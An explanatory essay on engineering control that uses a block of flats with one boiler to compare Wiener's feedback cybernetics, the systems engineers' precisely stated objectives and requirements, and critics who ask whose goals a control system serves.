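# Control by feedback and control by stated objectives: Norbert Wiener, the systems engineers and their critics

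## What control means in engineering, and the three views compared here

Control, in engineering, means making a machine or process behave in a desired way. A governor holds a steam engine near one speed while its load changes, and a thermostat does the same for a room's temperature. In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, to the study of control in animals and machines. Over the same years engineers on large projects, first in air defence and later in spaceflight, came to start from a written statement of what the system had to do. Companies, ministries and AI developers have since adopted both approaches. Their systems affect many people who had no part in writing the statement, and critics have long argued that no such statement can cover what all those people need.

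### A block of flats with one boiler

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one example. A block of twenty flats has a gas boiler in the basement, hot-water pipes to every flat, and a single thermostat in the ground-floor hall. The landlord pays for the gas.

The boiler, the pipes and the rooms make up the *system*. Nothing in nature marks that boundary. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, notes that a common definition of a system, a set of entities with relations between them, would cover just about everything bigger than an electron. Ryan concludes that "system" makes better sense as a way of looking at part of the world than as a property of that part. A heating engineer will usually leave the tenants outside the boundary. A tenant who opens a window at night then counts as a disturbance to the system, like the wind, rather than as a member of it with a reason for wanting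 air.

The *output* is the quantity being controlled, here the indoor temperature. The *input* is what the controller can adjust to change the output, here the heat from the boiler. A *disturbance* is anything else that changes the output, such as a frost or that open window. The *set point* is the target value for the output, 20 °C in this block.

Suppose that each kilowatt of heat keeps the flats half a degree warmer than the air outside, and that (for the moment) the hall and the flats are equally warm. With T for the indoor temperature, T_out for the outdoor temperature and u for the boiler's heat in kilowatts,

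T = T_out + 0.5u.

On an ordinary winter day of 5 °C, a boiler output of 30 kW keeps the flats at exactly 20 °C. A caretaker who knows this can set the boiler to 30 kW and leave it there. This is *open-loop* control, in which no measurement of the output affects the input. It works until the weather changes. If the temperature outside drops to 0 °C, the flats cool to 15 °C while the boiler stays at 30 kW.

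In *closed-loop* control a sensor measures the output, and the controller uses the reading to adjust the input. The returned information is *feedback*, and engineers call it *negative feedback* when it acts to shrink the gap between the actual temperature and the set point. Let the controller add 18 kW for every degree by which the temperature falls short of 20 (the 18 is the controller's *gain*, the strength of its response to a given error):

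u = 30 + 18(20 − T).

At 0 °C outside, the two equations together give T = 15 + 9(20 − T), so T = 19.5 °C. The shortfall drops from five degrees to half a degree, even though the rule contains no term for the weather. The same rule would also have made up most of the heat lost through a draughty stairwell.

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from a standard textbook, makes the same comparison for a car's cruise control. With the throttle fixed for 65 mph on the flat, a 1% gradient slows the car by 5 mph. Feedback reduces the effect of the hill by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 mph, though the car now also runs about 0.6 mph slow on a level road. More gain would reduce both errors. But real systems take time to respond, and with too much gain the feedback can make them unstable. This is why a public-address system squeals when someone turns it up too far.

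The figure of 20 °C came from nowhere in all this arithmetic. One way to get it is from an *objective function*, a formula that scores outcomes so that the best action is the one with the best score. Say the landlord believes that tenants are happiest at 21 °C, that their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from it, and that saving a kilowatt is worth w points of discomfort. The score to minimise is

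J = (T − 21)² + wu.

Each extra degree takes two more kilowatts, so J is lowest where 2(T − 21) + 2w = 0, or T = 21 − w. With w = 1, the best temperature is 20 °C. A landlord who cares more about the gas bill and sets w = 3 gets 18 °C, and the mathematics is equally sound. According to Ryan, operations research, the scientific study of military and later industrial decisions, traditionally worked this way. Somebody supplied a precise objective, and the analyst looked for the configuration that minimised the function.

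Large engineering projects also use *requirements*, which are statements of what the system must do or be, written so that somebody can check them. One for the block might read, "Every living room shall stay at 18 °C or above from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. whenever the outdoor temperature is above −5 °C." The *specification* is either the full set of requirements or the objective function together with its constraints. *Verification* is checking the system against its specification, as an inspector would by measuring the temperature in the living rooms. *Validation* is checking whether the system and the specification serve the people they are for, which can't be determined from temperature readings alone.

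Those people are among the *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who takes part in the system or is affected by it, whether or not they are consulted. In the block, the stakeholders include the landlord, the caretaker, a retired couple who are at home all day on the top floor, a nurse who works nights and sleeps through the warm hours, and arguably the neighbours downwind of the flue.

### Settling the goal and reaching it

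In any act of control, someone sets a goal and something then brings it about. In the block, the landlord picks 20 °C, and the thermostat and boiler maintain it. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, one of the early cyberneticians, drew the same division in a diagram that Ryan reproduces. One element sets the desired outcome, and a separate regulator has to produce it whatever the environment does. One person can also do both jobs, as when someone gets up and turns on a radiator.

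The two parts can fail separately. A stuck gas valve prevents the system from reaching its goal, and a plumber can fix it. But suppose the hall backs onto the boiler room. The thermostat in the hall reads 20 °C while the top floor is at 16 °C, even though every component works. The problem is that somebody used the hall's temperature as a measure of the flats' temperature. Pearson's chapter describes a similar case in a house. One of the textbook's authors renovated a kitchen and put the new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on the other side. Now the study gets cold whenever dinner is baking on a cold day.

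The same chapter tells a story, which sounds like a legend, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°". A supervisor on a routine tour noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The textbook concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control. The story shows at least as well that an instruction can specify the wrong thing, since the worker did exactly what it said by cooling the thermometer instead of the batch.

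Newer thermostats blur the division a little because they work out the set point themselves. They detect motion, learn when people are usually at home, and build a temperature profile from the pattern. The textbook counts this as artificial intelligence. Even so, somebody decided to infer how warm people want to be from movement in a hallway, which is poor evidence for a retired couple who sit still all afternoon on the top floor.

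### Control in the textbooks, the army and the office

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) collected definitions of control from several fields because they found that people who write about losing control of AI often do not define control. From engineering textbooks, they quote Norman Nise, who says the purpose of a control system is "obtaining a desired output with desired performance, given a specified input", and John Doyle and co-authors, who want to make an output "behave in a desired way by manipulating some input". The two definitions use "input" differently. Nise's input is the command, which in the block is the 20 °C on the dial, while Doyle's is what the controller manipulates, the boiler's heat.

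Both definitions contain the word "desired", but neither mentions whose desires these are. Pearson's list of requirements for good control has the same gap. The system must be stable, follow its reference signal closely, resist disturbances, and keep doing so when the designer's model is somewhat wrong, but nothing on the list concerns whether the reference was a good one. This does no harm for an aircraft on its approach, because the landing system on the ground supplies the glide path and nobody on board disputes it, but people in a block of flats do dispute the reference.

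Soldiers and managers use "control" to mean a relation between people. NATO's doctrine for joint operations, *AJP-3*, defines it as a commander's authority over "part of the activities" of subordinate units, along with the responsibility for carrying out orders. In *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, Coleman, a US Air Force colonel, instead defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. The people or systems that exercise control often act on the commander's behalf and have no authority of their own, just as a thermostat acts for a landlord.

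In management, Robert Anthony and Vijay Govindarajan, whom Chin and colleagues also quote, define control as the process by which managers "ensure that the people they supervise implement their intended strategies". The French industrialist Henri Fayol had similarly described control in 1916 as seeing that everything follows the adopted plan. A managing agent who reads the caretaker's boiler log every month exercises control in this sense.

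These definitions do specify whose goal it is, the commander's or the manager's. They also complicate the engineers' picture, because subordinates and tenants, unlike a boiler, have goals of their own. Some social theorists conclude that the word "control" should be used only for machinery. In a 2025 paper that Chin and colleagues discuss at length, Watson and Brezovec argue that nobody can command a social system from outside. In their view, one can only perturb it, and should aim for "attunement" to the way it already works. Chin and colleagues reply that observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions accordingly is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply seems right about steering, but it does not address whose goal the steering serves.

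### Three views and where they part

Wiener sees control as steering by feedback, in which a system reaches its goal by measuring the results of its actions and using them to correct the next ones. For the systems engineers, control begins with a precisely stated objective, so that they can design and test everything else against it. The critics argue that no way of specifying objectives captures what every affected person needs, so those people have to be able to reopen discussion of the goal.

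The three views are partly about different things. Wiener's view mainly explains how a system reaches a goal. The engineers' view concerns the step between the two parts of control, where a wish such as "keep the place warm" becomes something a contractor can build and an inspector can check. The critics are concerned with how people settle the goal in the first place. One of the critics, the British systems theorist Peter Checkland, wrote in 1981 about problems in which, as Ryan quotes him, "ends, goals, purposes are themselves problematic".

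A sensible landlord could act on all three views by fitting a thermostat, writing a heating specification and calling a tenants' meeting every autumn. The disagreement starts when someone claims that one of these makes another unnecessary, or that one of them cannot be done. It concerns five questions, all of which arise in the block of flats.

- Does feedback need an exact objective? The thermostat has a number to compare its reading with. A caretaker who turns the boiler up when tenants complain of the cold, and down when windows start to open, is also using feedback, and has no number at all.
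- What happens to a need that the objective leaves out? The formula J contains temperature and gas. It contains nothing about damp in the bathrooms or pipes that bang at night, so a controller that minimises J will accept any amount of either for a small saving in fuel.
- Can one objective stand for many people? The retired couple would like 22 °C at noon. The nurse, asleep at noon, would like 16 °C. The average is 19 °C, which neither of them asked for.
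- How complete are specifications in practice? The requirement quoted earlier covers living rooms and does not mention bedrooms. A more careful engineer might have caught that. Whether careful engineers generally do catch such things is a matter for evidence from real projects, and argument alone will not decide it.
- Who may change the goal once the system is running? The hall thermostat sits in a locked plastic box. The caretaker has the key, the landlord instructs the caretaker, and the tenants have a telephone number.

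## Wiener's view: control is steering by feedback

### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their height, Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to volunteer. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes how Wiener spent the next few years on an "anti-aircraft predictor", a device to compute where an enemy aircraft was about to be so that gunners on the ground could fire there. His partner was the engineer Julian Bigelow.

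Gunners needed such a device because aircraft had become so fast. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explains that a plane now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shell, so a shell aimed at the plane itself would pass behind it. The simplest remedy was to extend the plane's course in a straight line, which worked tolerably until the first shell burst and the pilot started to zigzag. Even then, the path already flown gave some information about the path to come, because pilots could not zigzag with complete freedom. Too sharp a turn makes a pilot black out and may break up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a frightened pilot tends to fall back on training.

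Wiener and Samuel Caldwell, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first tested the idea of predicting an aircraft's course from its past path on a mechanical computer that Bush had built. In the war project that followed, Wiener and Bigelow found that the better a design predicted a smooth course, the more easily a small irregularity threw it into oscillation, and the longer the oscillation lasted. They reached the best compromise by minimising the average squared error of the prediction, given the statistics of the flight paths.

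The predictor was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, and The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* adds that nobody ever fully built it. The Army preferred a simpler system from Bell Laboratories, according to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*. Wiener concluded that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight, though engineers did use the same principles to smooth noisy data.

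The lasting idea from this work concerned the people involved. A human gunner usually pointed the gun and a human pilot flew the target, so the designers needed a mathematical description of both. Wiener and Bigelow came to believe that voluntary movement depends on feedback in much the same way as a servomechanism, a powered device that corrects its own position or speed. If so, human movement should break down in the same way too. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

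### The 1943 paper

The three then wrote a seven-page article, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Scientists had grown suspicious of teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. The three thought science could keep the concept of purpose without the backward causation.

They look at an object only from outside, and leave what it consists of and how its parts fit together to a different kind of study. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies the object. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it by a series of divisions.

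They first distinguish active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only directs energy that stays outside it.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divide active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend the idea of purpose by appealing to ordinary experience. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the drink, not which muscles to contract or in what order.

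Few machines pass this test. A roulette wheel is random by design. A clock serves its owner's purpose but does not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. But Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

In positive feedback, as can happen in an amplifier, some of the output returns with the same sign as the input and adds to it. In negative feedback, an object's margin of error relative to its goal controls its behavior, and the returning signals keep it from overshooting. The three make their central claim about negative feedback: "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back."

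The sentences that follow considerably weaken the claim that all purpose requires negative feedback. To reach a goal, they say, an object needs signals from the goal "at some time". A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees to alter the strike once it has begun, so they class the strike as purposeful but "non-feed-back". In the terms of the heating example, the strike is open-loop, like the heating when the caretaker sets the boiler to 30 kW and walks away. The snake has to see the frog first, but looking before it moves does not correct an error in the movement. The claim therefore holds only if "feedback" includes taking aim, and their own definition is stricter than that.

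The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it and shows no sign of prediction. A cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Using a bow or sling takes a higher order still. Under this scheme, the boiler and thermostat in the block of flats are active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and non-predictive. A thermostat that starts the boiler before the tenants come home is predictive, like the cat.

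Rosenblueth and colleagues end by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This use of the word is compatible with determinism, because the torpedo turns in response to where the target is now, not because of a future event. They concede that their classification is somewhat arbitrary and that others would suit other purposes. They favour this one because it applies the same analysis to machines and living things, however differently the two are built.

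The paper's phrase "signals from the goal" causes trouble later. It suits a torpedo, whose goal is a ship that reflects light or makes a noise, but not a thermostat. A thermostat's goal, such as 20 °C, is only a mark on a dial and gives off no signal. The signals that matter come from the room.

### The steersman and the signalman

In 1948 Wiener described feedback as a way to make a motion follow a given pattern. The mechanism takes the difference between the pattern and the actual motion and uses it as a new input to bring the motion closer to the pattern. This description covers both a pattern set by a moving ship and one set by a number on a dial.

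In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues settled on the name "cybernetics" for the whole field of "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". Wiener gives two reasons for taking the name from *kybernetes*, the Greek word for steersman. One is that the first significant paper on feedback was James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, and "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of *kybernetes*. The other is that a ship's steering engine was one of the earliest and best-developed feedback devices. Tangherlini (2008), in *A brief etymology of cybernetics*, points out that Plato had already used the Greek term in connection with governance, and that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had used *cybernétique* for the art of government. Wiener learned of Ampère's use only after choosing the name.

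The steering engine shows what Wiener meant. When the helmsman turns the wheel, a steam valve opens and the engine starts to move the tiller. As the tiller comes round, it closes the valve. If friction or a heavy sea holds the tiller back, the valve admits more steam and the engine pushes harder. The rudder ends up at the angle set on the wheel in almost any sea.

Wiener invented none of this machinery, and said so. Besides Maxwell, he drew mainly on L. A. MacColl, whose *Fundamental Theory of Servomechanisms* (1946) set out when feedback helps and when it fails. Wiener borrows from MacColl the problem of holding a ship on course by gyrocompass. An obvious design turns the rudder at a speed proportional to the ship's deviation from its course, but it is unstable at any gain. It works once the engineer adds a second loop inside the first to hold the rudder's angle in proportion to the deviation.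 Wiener thought the body was similar. A voluntary movement involves many joints, so the loop that guides the hand needs other loops to maintain posture and muscle tone.

Governors, thermostats and servomechanisms were all familiar to engineers. According to Pickering, cybernetics began by generalising the idea of control by feedback as far as it would go, to animals and to intentional human action.

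Wiener's popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) extended this view of control to society and described control in terms of messages. In the 1954 revision, Wiener explains that controlling another person's actions means sending them a message in the imperative mood. For the control to be effective, the sender must also take account of any messages coming back that show whether the person has understood and obeyed. Giving an order to a machine works the same way. The person giving the order is aware of it going out and of a signal of compliance coming back, and it makes little difference whether the signal passed through a machine or another person in between.

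*Cybernetics* gives the example of a railway signalman, who moves switches and semaphore arms with levers in a tower. He cannot safely assume that they have moved with the lever, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm. Each one therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual position. Sailors give a similar confirmation when they repeat an order back to the officer who gave it. By this standard, the US Air Force colonel's definition of control as telling someone what to do describes only half of the process.

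Wiener also meant this as a criticism of how some people run organisations. The first edition of the book attacked the one-way chain of command, in which subordinates receive instructions but never report back. Wiener called it "an ideal held by many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". But a telltale shows the signalman only whether the switch has moved. If he has chosen the wrong line, the telltale will still show that the switch is correctly set for that line.

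### How a loop settles or fails to settle

With a small change to its controller, the block of flats shows how feedback goes wrong. The earlier rule worked out the boiler's heat afresh from each reading, and on a freezing day it left the flats half a degree cold. Suppose that the controller instead adjusts the boiler once an hour from wherever it stands, adding 2k kilowatts for every degree by which the flats fall short of 20 °C, and taking off as much when they are too warm. Each kilowatt is worth half a degree. If the weather holds steady and the flats respond fully within the hour, the temperature moves by k times the error:

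next temperature = present temperature + k × (20 − present temperature).

The error itself then follows a simpler rule,

next error = (1 − k) × present error.

Repeated multiplication by 1 − k makes the error vanish only if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so the loop settles when k lies between 0 and 2. If k is between 0 and 1, the temperature approaches 20 °C gradually from one side. If k is exactly 1, it reaches 20 °C in a single step. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots at every step, but by a smaller amount each time. Above 2, the overshoots grow. With k = 2.5 and a start at 18 °C, the temperature in the flats goes to 23, 15.5, 26.75 and then below 10 °C. When the loop settles, it leaves no half-degree shortfall, because the controller keeps adjusting until the error is gone.

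Now let the reading be an hour old. Perhaps the caretaker writes down the temperature on each round and sets the boiler by the previous entry. The rule becomes

next error = present error − k × previous error.

This loop settles only if k lies between 0 and 1. To see why, look for a pattern in which the error changes by the same factor r every hour. Substituting it into the rule gives

r² − r + k = 0.

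For k up to ¼, this equation has two real solutions between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without swinging. For larger k, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, so the temperature swings about the set point. The two solutions are equal in size and their product is k, so each has size √k, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k every hour. The swings die out if k is below 1, go on for ever in a six-hour cycle if k is 1, and grow if k is above 1.

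The table shows the temperature in °C, starting at 18. The flats were also at 18 °C an hour earlier in the columns that use the old reading.

| Hour | Fresh reading, k = 0.5 | Fresh reading, k = 1.5 | Hour-old reading, k = 0.5 | Hour-old reading, k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| 1 | 19.00 | 21.00 | 19.00 | 21.00 |
| 2 | 19.50 | 19.50 | 20.00 | 24.00 |
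| 3 | 19.75 | 20.25 | 20.50 | 22.50 |
| 4 | 19.88 | 19.88 | 20.50 | 16.50 |
| 5 | 19.94 | 20.06 | 20.25 | 12.75 |
| 6 | 19.97 | 19.97 | 20.00 | 18.00 |
| 7 | 19.98 | 20.02 | 19.88 | 28.88 |

A gain of 1.5 is safe when the controller uses current readings, but it makes the temperature unstable when the readings are an hour old. In the last column, the flats have already reached 21 °C after one hour, but the controller is still using the earlier reading of 18 °C and adds another three degrees. It keeps heating after it should have stopped, and later keeps cooling too long for the same reason.

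Wiener treats such limits more generally. In one example, which uses a different loop from the one in the table, the mechanism passes its input on after a fixed delay. That loop, too, is stable only while the feedback strength stays below 1. A mechanism with a single gradual lag, or two identical lags in a row, stays stable with any amount of feedback, but with three in a row there is a limit.

Reducing the gain is one way to stop such swings, but it slows the response. Wiener also mentions using prediction to make up for the delay, as a duck hunter does by correcting the gap between the gun's aim and the place where the duck is about to be. Another method, which he calls informative feedback, is to test how a system responds and then steer accordingly. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel small, quick turns, too slight to start a skid, to feel how slippery the surface is before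 reaching a bend.

### Two patients and a cat

Wiener's chapter on feedback begins in a neurological clinic. One patient walks with eyes fixed on the floor, kicks each leg forward, and falls when blindfolded. The patient's muscles are healthy, but late syphilis has damaged the part of the spinal cord that carries sensation from the joints, muscles and soles of the feet, a condition called tabes dorsalis. Without this sensation, the feedback loop that controls walking has to rely on sight, which is a poor substitute.

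The other patient seems well while sitting still. When offered a cigarette, the patient swings a hand past it, then back past it the other way, and continues in a violent oscillation. The same swinging empties a glass of water before it reaches the mouth. The patient's sensation is intact, but the cerebellum is injured. Wiener suggests that the cerebellum keeps the muscles' response in proportion to incoming sensations, which is the role of gain in the heating loop. In Rosenblueth and colleagues' description, the swings widen as the glass approaches the mouth, much like those in the last column of the table. Both patients have what doctors call ataxia, a failure to coordinate healthy muscles.

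Wiener called the tremor "a most significant confirmation" of the idea that feedback guides voluntary movement. It was a good guess, since Wiener and Bigelow had described the symptom before they knew it existed. But many things oscillate, and a likeness between a shaking hand and a hunting rudder does not show that they have the same cause. Some tremors also don't fit the pattern. In Parkinson's disease the shaking is typically worst at rest and often eases during deliberate movement. Wiener attributed it to a disorder of the loops that maintain posture.

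In Mexico in 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth attempted a harder test, which was to predict the rate of a muscle's contractions. They fixed a cat's thigh muscle to a lever and loaded it until a tap set off a rhythmic contraction called clonus. They then measured how single nerve impulses travelled through the parts of the circuit and applied the servo engineers' method for finding the frequency at which a loop oscillates. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rate ranged from 7 to 30, though it mostly stayed between about 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, which is generous given the spread, but the prediction was calculated from single impulses and not fitted to the tremor. Wiener and Rosenblueth were repeating the experiment as *Cybernetics* went to press, and Wiener noted that the result might turn out to be a refutation.

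### Having a purpose and serving one

Philosophers objected more to the word "purpose" than to the physiology. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950), of Brown University, examined the definitions that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave in 1943. He observed that under their definition of behaviour, an object that stays perfectly still while others move around it is behaving. Their definition of a goal depends entirely on the word "correlation", which they use only once and never define. Taylor took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation, but then far too much counts as purposeful. For example, a boiler that breaks down on the stroke of midnight has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, but nobody thinks that was its goal.

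Requiring negative feedback rules out the broken boiler, but it is not obviously enough to establish purpose. Taylor restates negative feedback as a case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. A pan of milk has no goal, yet it fits that description well enough when it boils over and puts out the flame beneath it.

Taylor also pointed out that people pursue things that are not there. Someone may grope in the dark for matches when there are none in the room, so no signals from matches can be guiding the search. For Taylor, acting with a purpose means wanting something and believing that one's actions will help bring it about. A torpedo has no wants or beliefs, so on this account it serves the purpose of the people who built and fired it but has none of its own.

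Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same journal that year. They argued that "purpose" is useful in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act, without speculating about the inner nature of whatever is acting. They had deliberately chosen a word that applies to both people and machines, because they held that both should be studied by the same methods. Recognising purpose from the act is a sensible rule for an experimenter, who can move the target and see whether the torpedo turns after it. A clock or a stray bullet would fail that test. The reply is less convincing about the person groping for matches. An observer can describe the groping, but can hardly say what it is for without mentioning something that the person believes.

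In 1943, Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow insisted that the concept of purpose was useful and that science should keep it. Wiener later retreated from this position. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he calls words such as "purpose" inadequate to precise scientific thinking. When biologists met viruses, which multiply but lack other marks of life, they had to decide whether to widen or narrow the word "life". Wiener thought that machines now posed the same sort of choice.

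The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought the dispute was about more than wording. In "A Critique of Cybernetics", published in 1953, he accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Sensors and motors joined by feedback give a machine a kind of perception and movement, but an animal also has needs. It has something to lose because it must keep acting to go on existing, whereas a torpedo goes on existing even when it sits idle in its rack.

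Wiener describes the body as containing an assembly of thermostats and governors that hold its temperature, blood chemistry and much else within narrow limits. A change of half a degree Celsius in body temperature is usually a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. The arithmetic of such a loop may be exactly the same as the boiler's. But the body's survival depends on its set point, while the hall is kept at 20 °C to suit the landlord's views on comfort and gas bills. Jonas's objection is compatible with Wiener's mathematics. It also meets the demand that Rosenblueth and Wiener had made three years earlier, since an observer can see that an animal that stops eating dies.

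### Where the goal comes from

A designer can build a good torpedo or thermostat without deciding whether it has a purpose of its own. But if the machine's purpose belongs to somebody else, it matters who that is, and the theory of feedback gives no way to find out. If someone turned the dial to 12 °C, the heating loop would settle there just as smoothly, even though the retired couple on the top floor would need their coats indoors.

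In each of Wiener's own examples, too, the goal is already given. The steering engine brings the rudder to the angle set by the wheel, the helmsman turns the wheel to keep a course, and the captain has given him the course. The torpedo seeks whatever target its makers designed it to seek. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener's description of how a person picks up a pencil begins after the person has chosen the pencil, with the words "Once we have determined on this". Wiener knew that this was dangerous and in 1960 published a warning about the purposes people put into machines, but he did not change his definition of control.

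## The systems engineers' view: control begins with a precisely stated objective

### From air defence to the Moon

In 1945 Bell Laboratories, whose gun-aiming system the US Army had preferred to Wiener's predictor, started work on a missile called Nike that could correct its course after launch. Radars on the ground tracked the enemy bomber and the missile, and a computer steered the missile by radio. This was control by feedback, as Wiener would soon describe it. But Bell left much of the detailed engineering to Douglas Aircraft, and before there was a missile to measure, the people designing the airframe needed written requirements, such as how sharply it would have to turn. According to Ryan, histories often count Nike among the first systems engineering projects.

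The term "systems engineering" goes back to Bell in the early 1940s, as Buede (2000) recounts in *(Brief) History of Systems Engineering*. Arthur Hall, an executive there, published an account of the company's practice in 1962 as *A Methodology for Systems Engineering*. The Open University's *The use of systems engineering in organisations* describes its five stages, from surveying possible projects to following up a system in use. The most relevant stage here is the planning of a single project, in which the engineers define the problem and select the objectives before they devise alternative designs, test each against the objectives and recommend the best to management. This order makes it harder to choose a design first and find a purpose for it afterwards.

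The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, came to focus on objectives by a different route. Operations researchers in the Second World War had mostly studied equipment already in service, asking, for example, how destroyers could best protect a convoy. RAND's analysts had to compare weapons that would not exist for years, for missions that were themselves uncertain. They called this work systems analysis. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) lists its elements as the objective, the alternatives, their costs, a model that predicts what each alternative will cost and achieve, and a criterion for ranking them. It gives the example of a man who wants a washing machine. He can compare prices and capacities to find the best buy. If he only wants to raise his family's standard of living, he has to choose between a car, a piano and a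 trip to Europe, and most of the work is deciding what the family wants.

RAND's analysts knew how badly people stated objectives. Charles Hitch, an economist there, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts usually settled on the first plausible objective function that came to mind. Quade and Boucher admitted that objectives are too often "multiple, conflicting, and obscure", and recommended that the analyst keep returning to them as the work goes on. In *Systems Analysis* (1972), Quade thought that analysts should question the decision-maker at length, because finding the best way to achieve the wrong objective is no help. In this tradition, then, the analyst often arrives at a precise objective after a good deal of work, and criticism that treats it as a naive starting point doesn't apply to the better practitioners.

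In 1961 Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller and, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, reorganised the military budget around objectives. Four years later President Lyndon Johnson told every federal department to do the same. Ryan thinks no other systems approach has affected society as much, partly because the planners of the Vietnam War relied on it heavily. Peter Checkland later labelled this family of methods "hard" systems thinking.

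By 1954 missiles had become too complicated for any one manufacturer, so the Air Force hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering for its first intercontinental missile while other firms built the parts. General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the later Minuteman missile, moved to Apollo in 1964 and brought the Air Force's strict control of design changes with him. Apollo's objective was unusually easy to check, because President John F. Kennedy had asked for a man to be landed on the Moon and returned safely by the end of the decade. NASA counted some 400,000 people and more than 20,000 companies and universities working toward that objective.

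The Defense Department issued a military standard for systems engineering in 1969. Today the main international standard for the whole life of a system is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, first published in 2002. The handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) follows that standard's processes closely, and NASA has its own handbook.

### From a wish to a signed document

Suppose the landlord of the block of flats decides to replace the heating. A systems engineer would start by listing the stakeholders, including the tenants, the caretaker, the gas inspector and the firm that will service the boiler. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition*, a section of its handbook, reminds engineers to look for "non-obvious stakeholders" early, since outside groups often hear about a project when it is almost too late. NASA mostly has in mind people who might benefit, such as scientists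 who could use a spacecraft to collect extra data. A neighbour downwind of the flue is also a non-obvious stakeholder, but one the project might harm.

The engineer then finds out what these people need. Needs describe the system from outside, in the users' terms, while requirements describe what the developer's product must do. *System Requirements Definition*, in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, gives the example of a coffee maker. The user needs it to stop heating the water at the chosen temperature, and the requirement is that it "shall stop the heating function" at that point. NASA's teams also write a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system from day to day, and agree with the stakeholders on a few measures of success.

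Engineers often interview each group separately, and the groups may want incompatible things without knowing it. Ji, Dickerson and Wilkinson (2023), in *Requirements Rationalization and Synthesis enabled by Model Synchronization*, describe the case of a factory's robotic arm. The owner of the production line wants it to move parts between two workbenches, the factory planner wants it to follow a fixed path, and the maintenance engineer wants to test all its functions. Their method compares the groups' needs in pairs and marks whether the two are equivalent, overlap or contradict each other, or whether one contains or implies the other. The engineers revise the lists until every pair is either equivalent or unrelated, and then merge them. The method is good for finding contradictions, but the people concerned still have to decide who gives way.

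The team then writes the requirements. At NASA, "shall" marks a requirement, "will" a statement of fact and "should" a goal, and each sentence contains one "shall". One example is a device that swivels a rocket engine to steer the vehicle. The first version is that it "shall provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes", which is too vague to build from. NASA turns this into four numerical requirements, each with a tolerance: swivel the engine by up to 9 degrees, at up to 5 degrees a second, with a force of 40,000 pounds and a frequency response of 20 cycles a second. The team records the reason beside each requirement so that people don't forget it.

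The engineers then divide the requirements among the parts. In the block, at half a degree per kilowatt, holding 18 °C when it is −5 °C outside takes 46 kW. If the pipes in the basement may lose up to 4 kW, the boiler has to deliver 50 kW. The engineers link each smaller requirement to the larger one it came from, which NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* calls bidirectional traceability. If the pipe fitter finds that the real loss is 6 kW, anyone can trace the problem up to the living rooms that will be cold and down to the boiler that would have to be bigger.

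Verification compares the finished product with each "shall" statement by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation takes place twice. Before design begins, NASA's reviewers check whether the requirements are well written, technically sound, acceptable to the stakeholders, feasible, verifiable and free of duplicates. A few trained reviewers remove the technical errors before the stakeholders see the requirements. Once the product exists, the team checks whether it does its job where people will use it. A heating system could pass every test in an empty building in June and still fail to keep tenants warm in January.

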